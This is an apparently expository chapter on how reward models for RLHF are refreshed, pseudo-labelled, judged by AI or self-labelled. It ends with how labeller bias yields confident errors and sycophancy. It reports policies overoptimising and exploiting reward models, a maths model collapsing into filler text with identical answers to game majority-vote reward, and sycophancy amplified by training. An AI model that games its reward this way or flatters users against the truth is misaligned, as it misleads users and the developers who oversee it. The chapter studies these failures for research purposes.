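Restarting each round from the original policy throws away the previous round's optimisation, but in Wolf and colleagues' experiments it worked better than continuing from the latest policy. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Results improved in every round when they sampled labels in the same way but restarted from the original policy.

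The continued policy's outputs had become less varied, which makes recovery harder. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy sometimes produces, so a better reward model has little effect if the policy almost never writes a good answer. The new labels are also less useful because they compare outputs with the same faults. In the summary example, a policy that writes the polite ending 99.9% of the time produces few summaries without it to reinforce or compare.

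Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a policy whose parameters lay between those of the previous round's starting and final policies. Performance improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. The method worked better with the larger reward model, and the researchers think it might eventually match or beat restarting from the original policy.

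So developers still need early stopping when they refresh the reward model. A developer who builds on the latest policy has to end each round before that policy goes badly wrong. A bad round does less harm if the developer restarts instead, because the damaged policy can be discarded and the labels on its mistakes are still useful. These results come from simulations, though, and have the usual limits of a gold model.

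### Updating without new human labels

Researchers can update a reward model without collecting new human labels by reusing selected old ones. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, paused reinforcement learning, had the current policy write answers, and searched about 75,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs for those most similar to these answers. They then trained the reward model further on up to 2,000 of the matching pairs and resumed reinforcement learning. The selected pairs changed as the policy did, with between 51% and 71% appearing in both rounds of selection.

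The experiments tested four ways of selecting pairs on a policy with 345 million parameters, with the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. After two rounds, the resulting policies won 53% to 59% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 pairs chosen without these methods. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on all 75,000 pairs, two of the four won 55% of comparisons and the other two won 41%.

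These results suggest that some old labels are more relevant to the current policy than others. But the experiment had only two rounds, and Krishna and Sahoo say they would have liked human judgments as well. The method also depends on finding old outputs that resemble the new ones. If the policy starts doing something nobody has labelled, the search can only return the nearest match, which may not indicate whether people like the new behaviour.

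Asghari and colleagues got the new labels for their continual updates from a larger reward model. A developer without a trustworthy larger model would still have to get labels from people.

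## Using a reward model to label new data

Most developers have no larger, more trusted reward model to supply labels, but they can use the one they trained themselves to rank new pairs of outputs, then train on its choices as pseudo-labels. A policy can learn something new from these labels because they come from a different model. It is harder to see why a reward model should improve by training on its own predictions.

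### Labelling pairs for a policy

*RLHF Workflow* describes an open recipe for running several rounds of preference training without collecting new human labels. The researchers could not afford to have people label each new policy's outputs, so they trained a reward model on ten public datasets and used it to label the outputs instead.

Those datasets contain about 849,000 labelled pairs. People supplied 32% of the labels, including some taken from Reddit votes on comments. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supplied the rest, so the feedback that this reward model approximates came mostly from AI.

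The reward model and the policy both came from Meta's Llama 3 family and had 8 billion parameters. Each round had three steps:

1. The current policy wrote 16 answers to each of 20,000 new prompts (another passage in the paper says eight).
2. The reward model scored the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred output in a new pair and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected output.
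3. The researchers trained the policy with DPO on all the pairs collected so far.

They also trained a model that reads two answers together and predicts which is better. It did better on reasoning problems, but comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 predictions, while scoring each answer with a reward model takes only 16.

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gives a wide score gap, so people are more likely to agree with the label, but it also tends to select answers that the reward model scores too highly.

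Three rounds produced 60,000 pseudo-labelled pairs, and the reward model stayed fixed throughout. The table compares the resulting policy with the starting policy and with one trained by DPO on an existing dataset. AlpacaEval 2 reports the percentage of a policy's answers that GPT-4 prefers to a reference model's, corrected for length. Arena-Hard is a harder test that GPT-4 also judges, and GSM-8K is a set of maths problems with known answers.

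| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 |
| DPO on an existing dataset | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 |
| Three rounds of pseudo-labels | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 |
| The same, with a penalty on length | 38.1 | 22.1 | 78.8 |
| The same, with a different reward model | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 |

The pseudo-labels clearly helped on the tests that GPT-4 judged. But GPT-4 had labelled about 62% of the reward model's training pairs, so the policy may partly have learned to produce outputs that GPT-4 rates highly. The comparison with ordinary DPO also changes two things at once, because the ordinary DPO policy trained on a different dataset and on other models' outputs.

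The last row used UltraRM-13B, an older reward model with a stronger preference for long answers. On AlpacaEval 2, its pseudo-labels gave a worse policy than ordinary DPO did. The researchers say UltraRM may favour code with many comments, which people find useless. Its labels were also easier to fit, so a low training loss did not mean they were good.

Even the better reward model slightly favored longer answers. The correlation between its scores and the length of the starting policy's answers was only 0.06, but the trained policy wrote much longer answers than the starting policy. Subtracting a small penalty for each character when ranking the answers cut their average length by 42%.

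One version scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2, higher than the version the researchers presented, but its results on academic tests dropped significantly. The researchers chose the version to present after people had looked at its answers to some random prompts, so the final choice still involved human judgment.

### Does a reward model generalise better than a policy?

*RLHF Workflow* conjectures that pseudo-labels help because a reward model usually generalises better than a policy. This is plausible, because recognising a good output is often easier than producing one. To mark down a summary of the flea post, a reward model only has to detect one false statement about a drug, while the policy has to avoid making any such statement throughout the summary.

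In the ideal case, DPO and reinforcement learning against a reward model produce the same policy from the same labels, so any advantage for the reward model must come from limited data or imperfect training.

Another, simpler explanation is that the reward model can rank the policy's current outputs, which a fixed dataset may not cover. This would help even if the reward model were no better at generalising.

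A fair test would compare how well a reward model and a DPO policy, trained from the same starting model on the same labels, predict people's choices between new outputs. The policy can predict these choices because DPO treats the change in an output's log probability as a reward. *RLHF Workflow* does not report such a test.

The paper cites earlier work in which pseudo-labels helped even though the reward model had learned from the same dataset as the policy. Extra labels therefore can't explain the improvement, though better coverage still could. The paper also cites a labelling model with only 0.4 billion parameters that helped a policy reach 26.4 on AlpacaEval 2. A model that small would probably write poor answers, so this is some evidence that ranking answers takes less ability than writing them.

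### Labelling pairs for another reward model

In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024), He, Wang and colleagues had reward models label their own training data. They used about 700,000 pairs from much the same public datasets as *RLHF Workflow*, but hid most of the labels. They trained a model on the remaining labels, then had it predict the better output in each pair whose label was hidden. They kept a prediction only if the model gave it a probability of at least 80%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4 under the Bradley-Terry model.

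Next, they trained a new model on the original labels and the pseudo-labels they had kept, and repeated the process twice. Each new model started from the original language model, so the previous one influenced it only through the pseudo-labels. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of outputs where the better output in each pair is known.

| | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
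|---|---|---|
| Original labels used | 175,000 | 43,750 |
| Accuracy with those labels only | 52.4% | 68.8% |
| After one round of pseudo-labels | 55.3% | 79.0% |
| After two rounds | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| After three rounds | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| Accuracy with all the labels | 65.8% | 86.2% |

By the third round, 308,000 of Llama's 352,000 training pairs had pseudo-labels. Using only a sixteenth of the original labels, Llama scored within about two points of the model trained on all of them.

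Fourfold is a better estimate of the reduction in labels needed than sixteenfold. When He and colleagues trained the same model on 175,000 original labels and no pseudo-labels, it scored 83.7%, so the pseudo-labels helped about as much as 131,000 additional labels. Adding another 525,000 labels raised the score by only 2.5 percentage points, so coming close to the model trained on all the labels is less impressive than it seems.

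People supplied only about a third of the original labels in these datasets, according to the counts in *RLHF Workflow*, although He et al. describe those labels as human. The experiment therefore mostly shows how well pseudo-labels can replace labels from GPT-4.

The better reward model also produced a better policy. He and colleagues had the Gemma reward model label the same pairs before and after its three rounds, then trained a policy with DPO on each set of labels. On a test judged by GPT-4, the policy trained on the earlier labels scored 1.76 out of 10, and the one trained on the later labels scored 2.29. Both policies were weak, and this was a single comparison.

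### Why labelling everything changes nothing

He et al. say that training on all the pseudo-labels, without a threshold, would give a model that performs the same as the old one. They cite a textbook for this claim and do not test it, but it makes intuitive sense.

Suppose the reward model gives Summary A a 73% chance of being preferred to Summary B. If the developer uses that exact prediction as the label, 73% of the label's weight favours A and 27% favours B. Training the reward model on this label pushes it towards A by 0.73 × 0.27 and towards B by 0.27 × 0.73, so the pushes cancel and the model does not change.

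He and colleagues record only the winner of each pair, so the two pushes no longer cancel, and training widens the gap between the scores. But the pseudo-labels match the old model's own rankings, so a new model that fits them all will make the same choices with more confidence and the same accuracy. In practice, the new model won't fit every label, so its accuracy may rise or fall slightly.

Leaving out the doubtful pairs means the new model isn't trained to repeat the old model's guesses about them, and can generalise from the clearer cases instead. For example, the old model might confidently reject summaries that get a drug's name wrong but be unsure about summaries that get the dose wrong. A new model trained on the confident cases might learn to penalise both mistakes. This works only if the confident labels are mostly right and what the new model learns from them also applies to the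 doubtful pairs.

### Other ways to select pseudo-labels

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) started with 15% of the labels in each of four datasets and changed its rule for selecting pairs during training. The reward model estimates the probability that each output is good. In early rounds, the method kept pairs in which one output was above 55% and the other below 45%. When few pairs met that rule, it switched to pairs whose probabilities differed by a set amount, including pairs of two good outputs or two bad ones.

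Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points. On average, it ended 0.3 points below the accuracy of models trained on all the labels, though it was higher in five of the twelve cases. Some of these results provide little evidence about pseudo-labels, however. On questions from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, one model scored 69% whether it was trained on 15% of the labels or all of them, so adding the hidden labels made little difference.

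More human labels still helped on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Combining pseudo-labels with 15% of the human labels gave an accuracy of 68.6%, and combining them with 60% gave 71.8%. Using all the human labels without pseudo-labels gave 70.5%.

The second round helped least, and in one case it lowered accuracy, which conflicts with the paper's proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next. The proof assumes that confident predictions are right more than half the time, and takes for granted that retraining on them improves the model. But suppose a model is right about 70% of all pairs and only 55% of the pairs it is confident about. If its mistakes on those confident pairs follow a pattern that the next model can learn, retraining will probably make it worse.

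In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) select labels by agreement instead of probability. Eight times for each pair of outputs, their reward model writes a critique and then names the better one. The pseudo-label combines the average of these eight verdicts with the average of the pair's pseudo-labels from earlier in training. The model then earns reward for verdicts that match the pseudo-label, plus a small bonus when its critique resembles the others.

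The average score of a model with 8 billion parameters on five tests rose from 70.9 to 73.5. With the original labels, the same kind of training raised it to 72.5. Without the earlier pseudo-labels, the model scored 70.4, slightly worse than before any training.

Liang and colleagues say that their method needs no human annotations, but they used human labels to choose the training pairs. They removed every pair for which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. Any unanimous verdict on the remaining pairs was therefore wrong, which made agreement among the verdicts a misleading sign of accuracy for those pairs.

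Even so, the pseudo-labels matched the original labels 80% of the time at the start of training and 91.5% after 320 steps. When Liang and colleagues removed the wrong pseudo-labels and retrained the model, its average score barely changed, from 73.5 to 73.3. A modest share of wrong labels apparently does little harm to average accuracy, though it could do more if many of the mistakes were in the same direction.

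### What pseudo-labels cannot add

All these methods compute pseudo-labels from existing labels, a pretrained model and some unlabelled outputs. Nobody asks a person about the new pairs. Let $H$ stand for people's preferences, $L$ for the existing labels, $\theta_0$ for the pretrained model and $\hat{Y}$ for the pseudo-labels. For a fixed set of unlabelled outputs,

$$I(H;\hat{Y}) \le I(H;L,\theta_0),$$

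where $I(A;B)$ is the mutual information between $A$ and $B$, or how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds that calculations on a piece of evidence cannot produce more information about its source than the evidence already contained.

Llama's 308,000 pseudo-labels therefore contain no information about people beyond what was in the 43,750 original labels and the pretrained model. This is also why they do not raise Aouad and colleagues' label ceiling.

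The inequality assumes that the choice of unlabelled outputs reveals nothing about people's preferences. ConsistRM breaks this assumption because human labels determined which pairs it trained on.

The pretrained model may also contain a lot of information about people, because it has learned from text that people wrote and sometimes from other preference labels. For example, the reward model in *RLHF Workflow* started from the version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained on preferences. Counting only the labels in the final dataset understates the evidence behind such a model.

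### What pseudo-labels can still do

The inequality limits the evidence available to a model, but the model can still get better at using that evidence. Similarly, a student who knows the rules of algebra has all the information needed to solve an equation but still improves with practice. Reward models predict preferences less accurately than their evidence allows, and training on pseudo-labels can narrow the gap.

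Some of the improvement may come from drawing out knowledge the model gained in pretraining. He and colleagues tried their method on PairRM, an existing reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, without any new labels. Its average accuracy rose from 58% to 70%, and its accuracy on safety questions from 40% to 89%. Accuracy of 40% is worse than guessing, which suggests a consistent mistake, such as preferring answers that comply with harmful requests. Correcting one tendency like that could fix many answers. He and colleagues suggest that PairRM's original training lacked safety data, but the experiment does not show where the correction came from.

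Pseudo-labels can also average out noise in individual human labels. In *AlpacaFarm*, one person picks the majority's choice about 65% of the time. If a reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs picks it 80% of the time, its pseudo-label is a better guess at the majority view than a label from one more person.

This might explain why pseudo-labels sometimes beat real ones. In Huang, Fan and colleagues' experiments on summaries, one model scored 65.5% with pseudo-labels and 15% of the human labels, compared with 63.6% with all the human labels. However, averaging does not remove a bias that most labelers share.

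The main benefit of pseudo-labels for training a policy is probably coverage. The reward model can apply what it learned from human labels to the outputs the policy writes now, including kinds that were rare in the original data. But a pseudo-label looks the same whether the reward model learned from thousands of relevant human labels or almost none.

### How a confident error survives the threshold

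Suppose the human labels include only six pairs of summaries that differ just in whether they end with a polite request for advice. Labelers pick the summary with the request in five of them, although people in general prefer the one without it 60% of the time. The chance of a sample at least this misleading is about 4%. That is small for any one feature, but a reward model learns about so many features that some errors of this kind are likely.

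The labels also include 100 pairs that differ only in whether they describe the flea drug correctly, and the accurate summary wins 78 of them. A simple Bradley-Terry model with one number for each feature will match these proportions. The developer then has the model label 100 new pairs of each kind, keeps the labels with a probability of at least 80%, and retrains the model on the human labels and pseudo-labels together:

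| What differs | Human labels | Prediction before | Pseudo-labels kept | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite ending | 5 of 6 favour the ending | 83% for the ending | 100, all for the ending | 99% for the ending |
| Accuracy | 78 of 100 favour accuracy | 78% for accuracy | None | 78% for accuracy |

The threshold filters preferences by how strongly the model favours one output, regardless of how much evidence supports that preference. It therefore keeps a mistaken preference based on six labels and discards a correct one based on 100.

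The mistake then spreads to other pairs. One such pair has an accurate summary without the ending and an inaccurate one with it. Before retraining, the ending adds 1.6 points and accuracy adds 1.3, so the model gives the inaccurate summary a 58% chance of being preferred, which is too uncertain to pass the threshold. After retraining, the ending adds 4.7 points, and the chance rises to 97%. Pairs like this will pass the threshold in the next round, and training on their labels will make the model give less weight to accuracy.

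The mistake also becomes harder to correct. Before the pseudo-labels, four more human labels against the ending would have brought its effect on the score to zero. Afterwards, it would take 104. Developers can avoid this by storing pseudo-labels separately, so they can delete them when new human labels arrive. Recording the exact probabilities would also have kept the prediction at 83%, although the model would have learned nothing about the ending from the extra pairs.

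Real reward models learn many features together, so evidence about one can correct a mistake about another. According to He and colleagues, the better answers to RewardBench's difficult chat questions tend to be simpler, while its ordinary chat questions favour longer answers. Over three rounds of pseudo-labelling, Llama's accuracy on the difficult questions rose from 41% to 59%, Gemma's stayed at 36%, and PairRM's fell from 53% to 43%. PairRM's average accuracy still improved in every round, so the average alone would not have revealed this drop.

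## Labels from an AI judge or from the model being trained

A reward model's pseudo-labels reflect what it learned from human comparisons, including any mistakes. An AI judge is a general language model that needs no human comparisons for the task. It reads a written instruction, such as "choose the more accurate summary", and picks one of two outputs. If someone notices that the judge favours polite endings that people dislike, the developer can add a sentence to the instruction instead of paying for new labels.

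People still write the judge's instruction, and people wrote the text from which the judge learned to follow instructions. Many judges have also learned from human preference labels that developers collected for other purposes.

### Which labels people supplied for Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model that had already been trained to be helpful, using RLHF with human labels. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and a language model wrote another 140,335. The helpful model answered each prompt, criticised its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote it. It repeated the last two steps until it had four revisions. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions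 and on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two replies to each of the 182,831 provocative prompts, and a separate pretrained model read both replies and one principle. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probability that this model assigned to each reply as the preference label.

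| Comparisons for | Labeller | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | People | 135,296 |
| Harmlessness | Language model | 182,831 |

A single reward model learned from both sets, so 57% of its training labels came from another model. The reinforcement learning then worked the same way as in ordinary RLHF.

Even for harmlessness, human oversight went beyond the list of principles that the paper's abstract calls "the only human oversight". The model that criticised the replies had learned from human preference labels, and the researchers wrote worked examples for the models. They also reworded some principles after seeing policies overreact to users' questions.

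Crowdworkers found the policy trained on AI labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained only on human labels. But they had been told to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. The human labels for harm were collected earlier, without this instruction, and Bai and colleagues think they probably rewarded evasive replies. The AI labels may have won because they fitted the new standard better, so the result is weak evidence that a model is a better judge than a person. AI labels are easier to update when the standard changes, because rewriting a principle is much quicker than collecting tens of thousands of human comparisons again.

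The policy could also overoptimise the AI labels. After too much training, it answered most provocative prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", much like the polite ending in the summary example.

When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to write more extreme replies. Restricting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% made the policy's behaviour more robust. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of only 0.4, compared with 4.6 for a 99% label.

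### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared human and AI labels more cleanly. They used the largest version of the company's PaLM 2 language model to label pairs of outputs that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a policy against each. The policies and reward models used the smallest version of PaLM 2.

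The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which human evaluators preferred the first policy to the second. The starting policy had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels against starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| AI labels from the smallest PaLM 2 against starting policy | 68% | not tested |
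| Direct scoring by the smallest PaLM 2 against starting policy | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between human labels and labels from the largest model was statistically significant. For harmlessness, evaluators rated each reply separately and judged 64% of the starting policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. The harmless rate doesn't measure helpfulness, so a policy could raise it by refusing more often.

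Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. They found that combining the two kinds of label did no better than human labels alone, but they tried only a few ways of combining them.

Human labels still helped choose the judge's instructions. For each task, the researchers tried several prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 labelled pairs and used the one whose answers most often matched the human labels. The best prompts reached 78% agreement on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. They compared the summary figure with the 73% to 77% agreement between people in the same dataset. That comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, because they had kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeller was confident.

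Agreement on summaries fell from 78% to 74% and then to 63% as the judges got smaller. Smaller judges' choices also depended more on which output came first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Despite the lower agreement, the policy trained on the smallest judge's labels beat the starting policy almost as often as the one trained on the largest judge's labels.

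The two kinds of label may lead to different faults. When the researchers read the summaries, they found that policies trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age. Policies trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post didn't ask that. A blind comparison of 70 examples showed no significant difference in quality, so these patterns may not be general.

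### Scoring outputs without a reward model

In the last row of the table, the judge scored the policy's outputs during reinforcement learning, with no reward model in between. It rated each output from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the possible ratings by their probabilities:

$$s(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\,|\,y,x).$$

If the judge gives a summary a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, the summary scores 7.4. The researchers then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1.

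Direct scoring did better than training a reward model on labels from the same small judge. People preferred its summaries 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because a reward model only approximates the judge it learns from and goes out of date as the policy changes. A judge that reads each new output avoids both problems, but the developer has to run it on every sample. The policy can still exploit the judge's mistakes, as in *Rubric Dropout*.

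For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model. After training, the policy won 66% of comparisons with its starting version. But the judge did not change during training, so this experiment does not show what happens when both change together.

### A model that labels its own outputs

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model being trained as the judge, so the judge changed between rounds. The model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five against a written list of criteria. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO. The improved model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

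The first version in the table learned only from the initial data, which included 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to judge. The second version added labels from the model itself.

| Version | Self-labelled pairs added | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length, relative to the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
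| Second | 3,964 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Third | 6,942 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments and aren't corrected for answer length, so some of the improvement may come from longer answers, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and the later versions did better there too. Maths barely benefited, and the score on GSM-8K fell from 60.3 to 57.7 between the first and third versions.

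The increase in agreement with human rankings is the more surprising result, because the later rounds included no new examples of judging. But most of the judge's ability came from people. Before it saw any examples of judging, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Training on the 1,630 examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-labelling added only three points. The model wrote the explanations in the 1,630 examples, but the researchers kept only the ones whose scores matched human rankings.

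The experiment also relied on other models. A fixed version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained as a chat assistant wrote the new prompts. During each round, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive versions of the policy so that the researchers could decide when to stop. Claude 2 could therefore have caught a decline before it went far.

Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off eventually. They ran only two rounds of self-labelling and did not establish whether reward hacking could occur.

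### When the labels follow the policy

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a follow-up called Meta-Rewarding. Its developers argue that a judge that stops improving limits the feedback and leads to reward hacking. The same model therefore also grades its own judgments, and training on those grades updates the judge. This could make the judge more consistent, but the grades add no new evidence about what people prefer.

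A simpler kind of self-reward shows the risk. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, an output's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Putting this reward into the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with the current model as the reference, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y|x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y|x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

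With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the model starts with a 60% chance of giving one answer and 40% of giving another, the first answer's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This helps if the more likely answer is better, but otherwise makes the model more confident in a mistake. If the starting model supplied both the reward and the reference in every round, the first answer's share would rise to 69% and stay there.

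Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) found a similar difference in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model without showing it any correct answers. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer became the label, and every solution that ended with it received a reward of 1.

On two of the three training sets, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. Training for longer on the easier of the two large sets also led to a collapse.

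The model can most easily raise its reward by giving the same answer in every solution. The average reward is 0.63 if 20 of the 32 solutions agree and 1 if all 32 do, even when their shared answer is wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues then had the original model label all the problems by majority vote before training and kept those labels fixed. Training was much more stable than with changing labels, and accuracy was about as high. A policy that gives the same answer to every problem now earns a reward only on the few problems whose stored label matches that answer. Fixed labels keep the original model's mistakes, but the policy can no longer raise its reward by changing the labels.

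Correct answers were still useful for deciding when to stop training. Holding out 1% of the hard training set, about 174 problems, was enough to find a stopping point with close to peak accuracy on the other tests. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse.

### Why preferences may behave differently

Thirty-two solutions to a maths problem can share a final answer, but 32 summaries of the flea post will probably all be different. There is no majority to reward, so a preference judge has to score the summaries by some other standard, and the policy may not be able to get a high reward by repeating the same output.

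Yuan and colleagues' method also gives the policy less influence over its own labels. Each version of the model labels all its pairs before the next round of training starts, so the labels change only between rounds. Their experiment had two rounds of self-labelling, while the labels in the maths experiment could change at each of several hundred steps. Their model did not collapse, but with so few label changes, this is weak evidence that changing labels are safe when training on preferences.

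The advantage of fixed labels in maths may not extend to preference labels either. A stored maths answer can be used to check any solution the policy writes later, but a stored preference label covers only two particular summaries. When the policy writes new ones, a person or a model has to judge them. A fixed judge is the closest equivalent to a fixed answer key, but a policy can find outputs that the judge overrates.

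Whether a labeller changes probably matters less than whether the changes bring in evidence from outside the policy. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, agents exploited the frozen reward model and recovered when the reward model kept learning from new labels, which came from people or from the game's true score. The maths experiment seems to show the opposite, but its labels changed only because the policy did.

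Older labels may help with preferences too. ConsistRM did worse without its pseudo-labels from earlier in training, but that experiment trained a reward model to judge pairs rather than having a policy label its own outputs.

Majority voting also works best when wrong answers differ from each other, as they often do in maths. Mistakes about preferences may not vary in this way, because a judge biased towards long answers will tend to favour them in every vote. Without known correct answers, the developer would also find it harder to notice a decline, so checking for one would require people or a judge trusted for some other reason.

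### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026

These experiments used models that are several generations old. Recent documents from Anthropic and OpenAI say little about how the companies label preferences today.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says it works with data platforms whose workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". So people still choose between outputs, but the passage does not give the number of labels they supply or their share of the total.

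Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's training data. It also lists chats from users who gave feedback or allowed the company to use their data, and synthetic data from language models. It does not say whether people or models labelled the preference data.

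OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not mention preference labels. It says that OpenAI used earlier GPT models to generate synthetic data, and that the company, its vendors and experienced professionals created data for a wide variety of tasks. Any of this data might include preference labels, but readers can't tell from the summary. The form that both companies filled in has no question about who or what labelled the training data, so a company can complete it without disclosing this.

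In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes part of the model's better alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean human labels, a reward model, an AI judge or automatic checks. These documents therefore do not show how far either company has replaced human preference labels, or what other laboratories do.

### Are written instructions the only oversight left?

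Lee and colleagues' policies did about as well when trained on AI labels as on human ones. A short instruction to the judge can have a large effect. When Yuan and colleagues tried two scoring prompts on the same model, its agreement with human rankings was 65.1% with one and 26.6% with the other. These results partly support the view of some people who expect AI judges to take over nearly all preference labelling, leaving humans to write the instructions and perhaps check a few results.

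But that difference also shows why a developer can't trust an instruction without testing it. Both prompts asked for a score out of five, and the researchers needed human rankings to learn how well each one worked. Bai and colleagues likewise revised their principles after looking at what the policies did. In both cases, people helped set the standard by judging outputs as well as describing what they wanted.

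The instruction also leaves many decisions to the judge. For example, a judge told to prefer the less harmful reply still has to decide whether a blunt warning is worse than a vague refusal. It does so based on its earlier training, which may have included many thousands of human preference labels. Replacing the judge can therefore change the labels even if the instruction stays the same.

A developer who already has a good judge might train the next model without any new human comparisons. That model could then judge its successor, and so on. The original human labels would still influence each generation, but they would become less and less informative about the outputs being judged. Yuan and colleagues' two rounds are too few to show how long the models would keep improving.

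## Errors that reward models take over from human labellers

Fresh human labels can correct a reward model only where it mispredicts what people prefer. If people are wrong and the reward model predicts their preferences accurately, it could pass every test against human labels and still train the wrong behaviour.

### How a 60% preference becomes a habit

Suppose people ask a chatbot how often a dog can safely take a certain flea drug. Some answers confidently give the wrong interval. Others give the right one but add that it depends on the dog's weight and advise checking with a vet. Labelers can't quickly look this up, and they pick the confident wrong answer 60% of the time.

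A reward model that predicts the labels perfectly learns exactly this preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it scores the confident answer log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. The error comes entirely from the gap between the labels and people's considered judgment.

If the starting policy gives the confident wrong answer 10% of the time, the exact solution of the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.05$ multiplies the odds of that answer by about 3,300. The policy then gives it 99.7% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for weaker preferences, along with the result of best-of-n sampling:

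| Labelers who prefer the wrong answer | Score gap | Wrong answers after reinforcement learning | Wrong answers with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 20% | 81% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 86% | 81% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 99.7% | 81% |

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a 51% preference for the confident answer is as harmful as a 60% one. In both cases, best-of-n selects the confident answer whenever it appears among the 16 draws.

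The usual checks would miss this error. A reward model that always scored the correct answer higher would match only 40% of the labels on these pairs, so a developer who compared reward models by their agreement with the labels would choose one that favours the wrong answer. The KL divergence would be about 2.3 nats, far below the 14 nats of the larger Reddit policy. Collecting new labels would produce the same 60% preference for the wrong answer.

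### When labelers favour agreement

Confidence can mislead labelers, and so can agreement with the user. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how a bias in the labels can increase sycophancy.

One analysis divides answers to a user's false claim into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, training makes agreement more common if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When optimisation is light, it is enough to compare the two groups' average reward scores.

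Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a difference between the average rewards of the two kinds of answer. The difference depends on the average log odds that labelers pick the agreeing answer, so the strength of their preferences counts as well as the direction. Suppose labelers prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but the tenth correction is so clear that they prefer it 99% of the time. The average is then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, and training reduces sycophancy. A mild bias toward agreement may therefore not increase sycophancy in a policy that occasionally writes an excellent correction, even though it would in a policy whose corrections are all clumsy.

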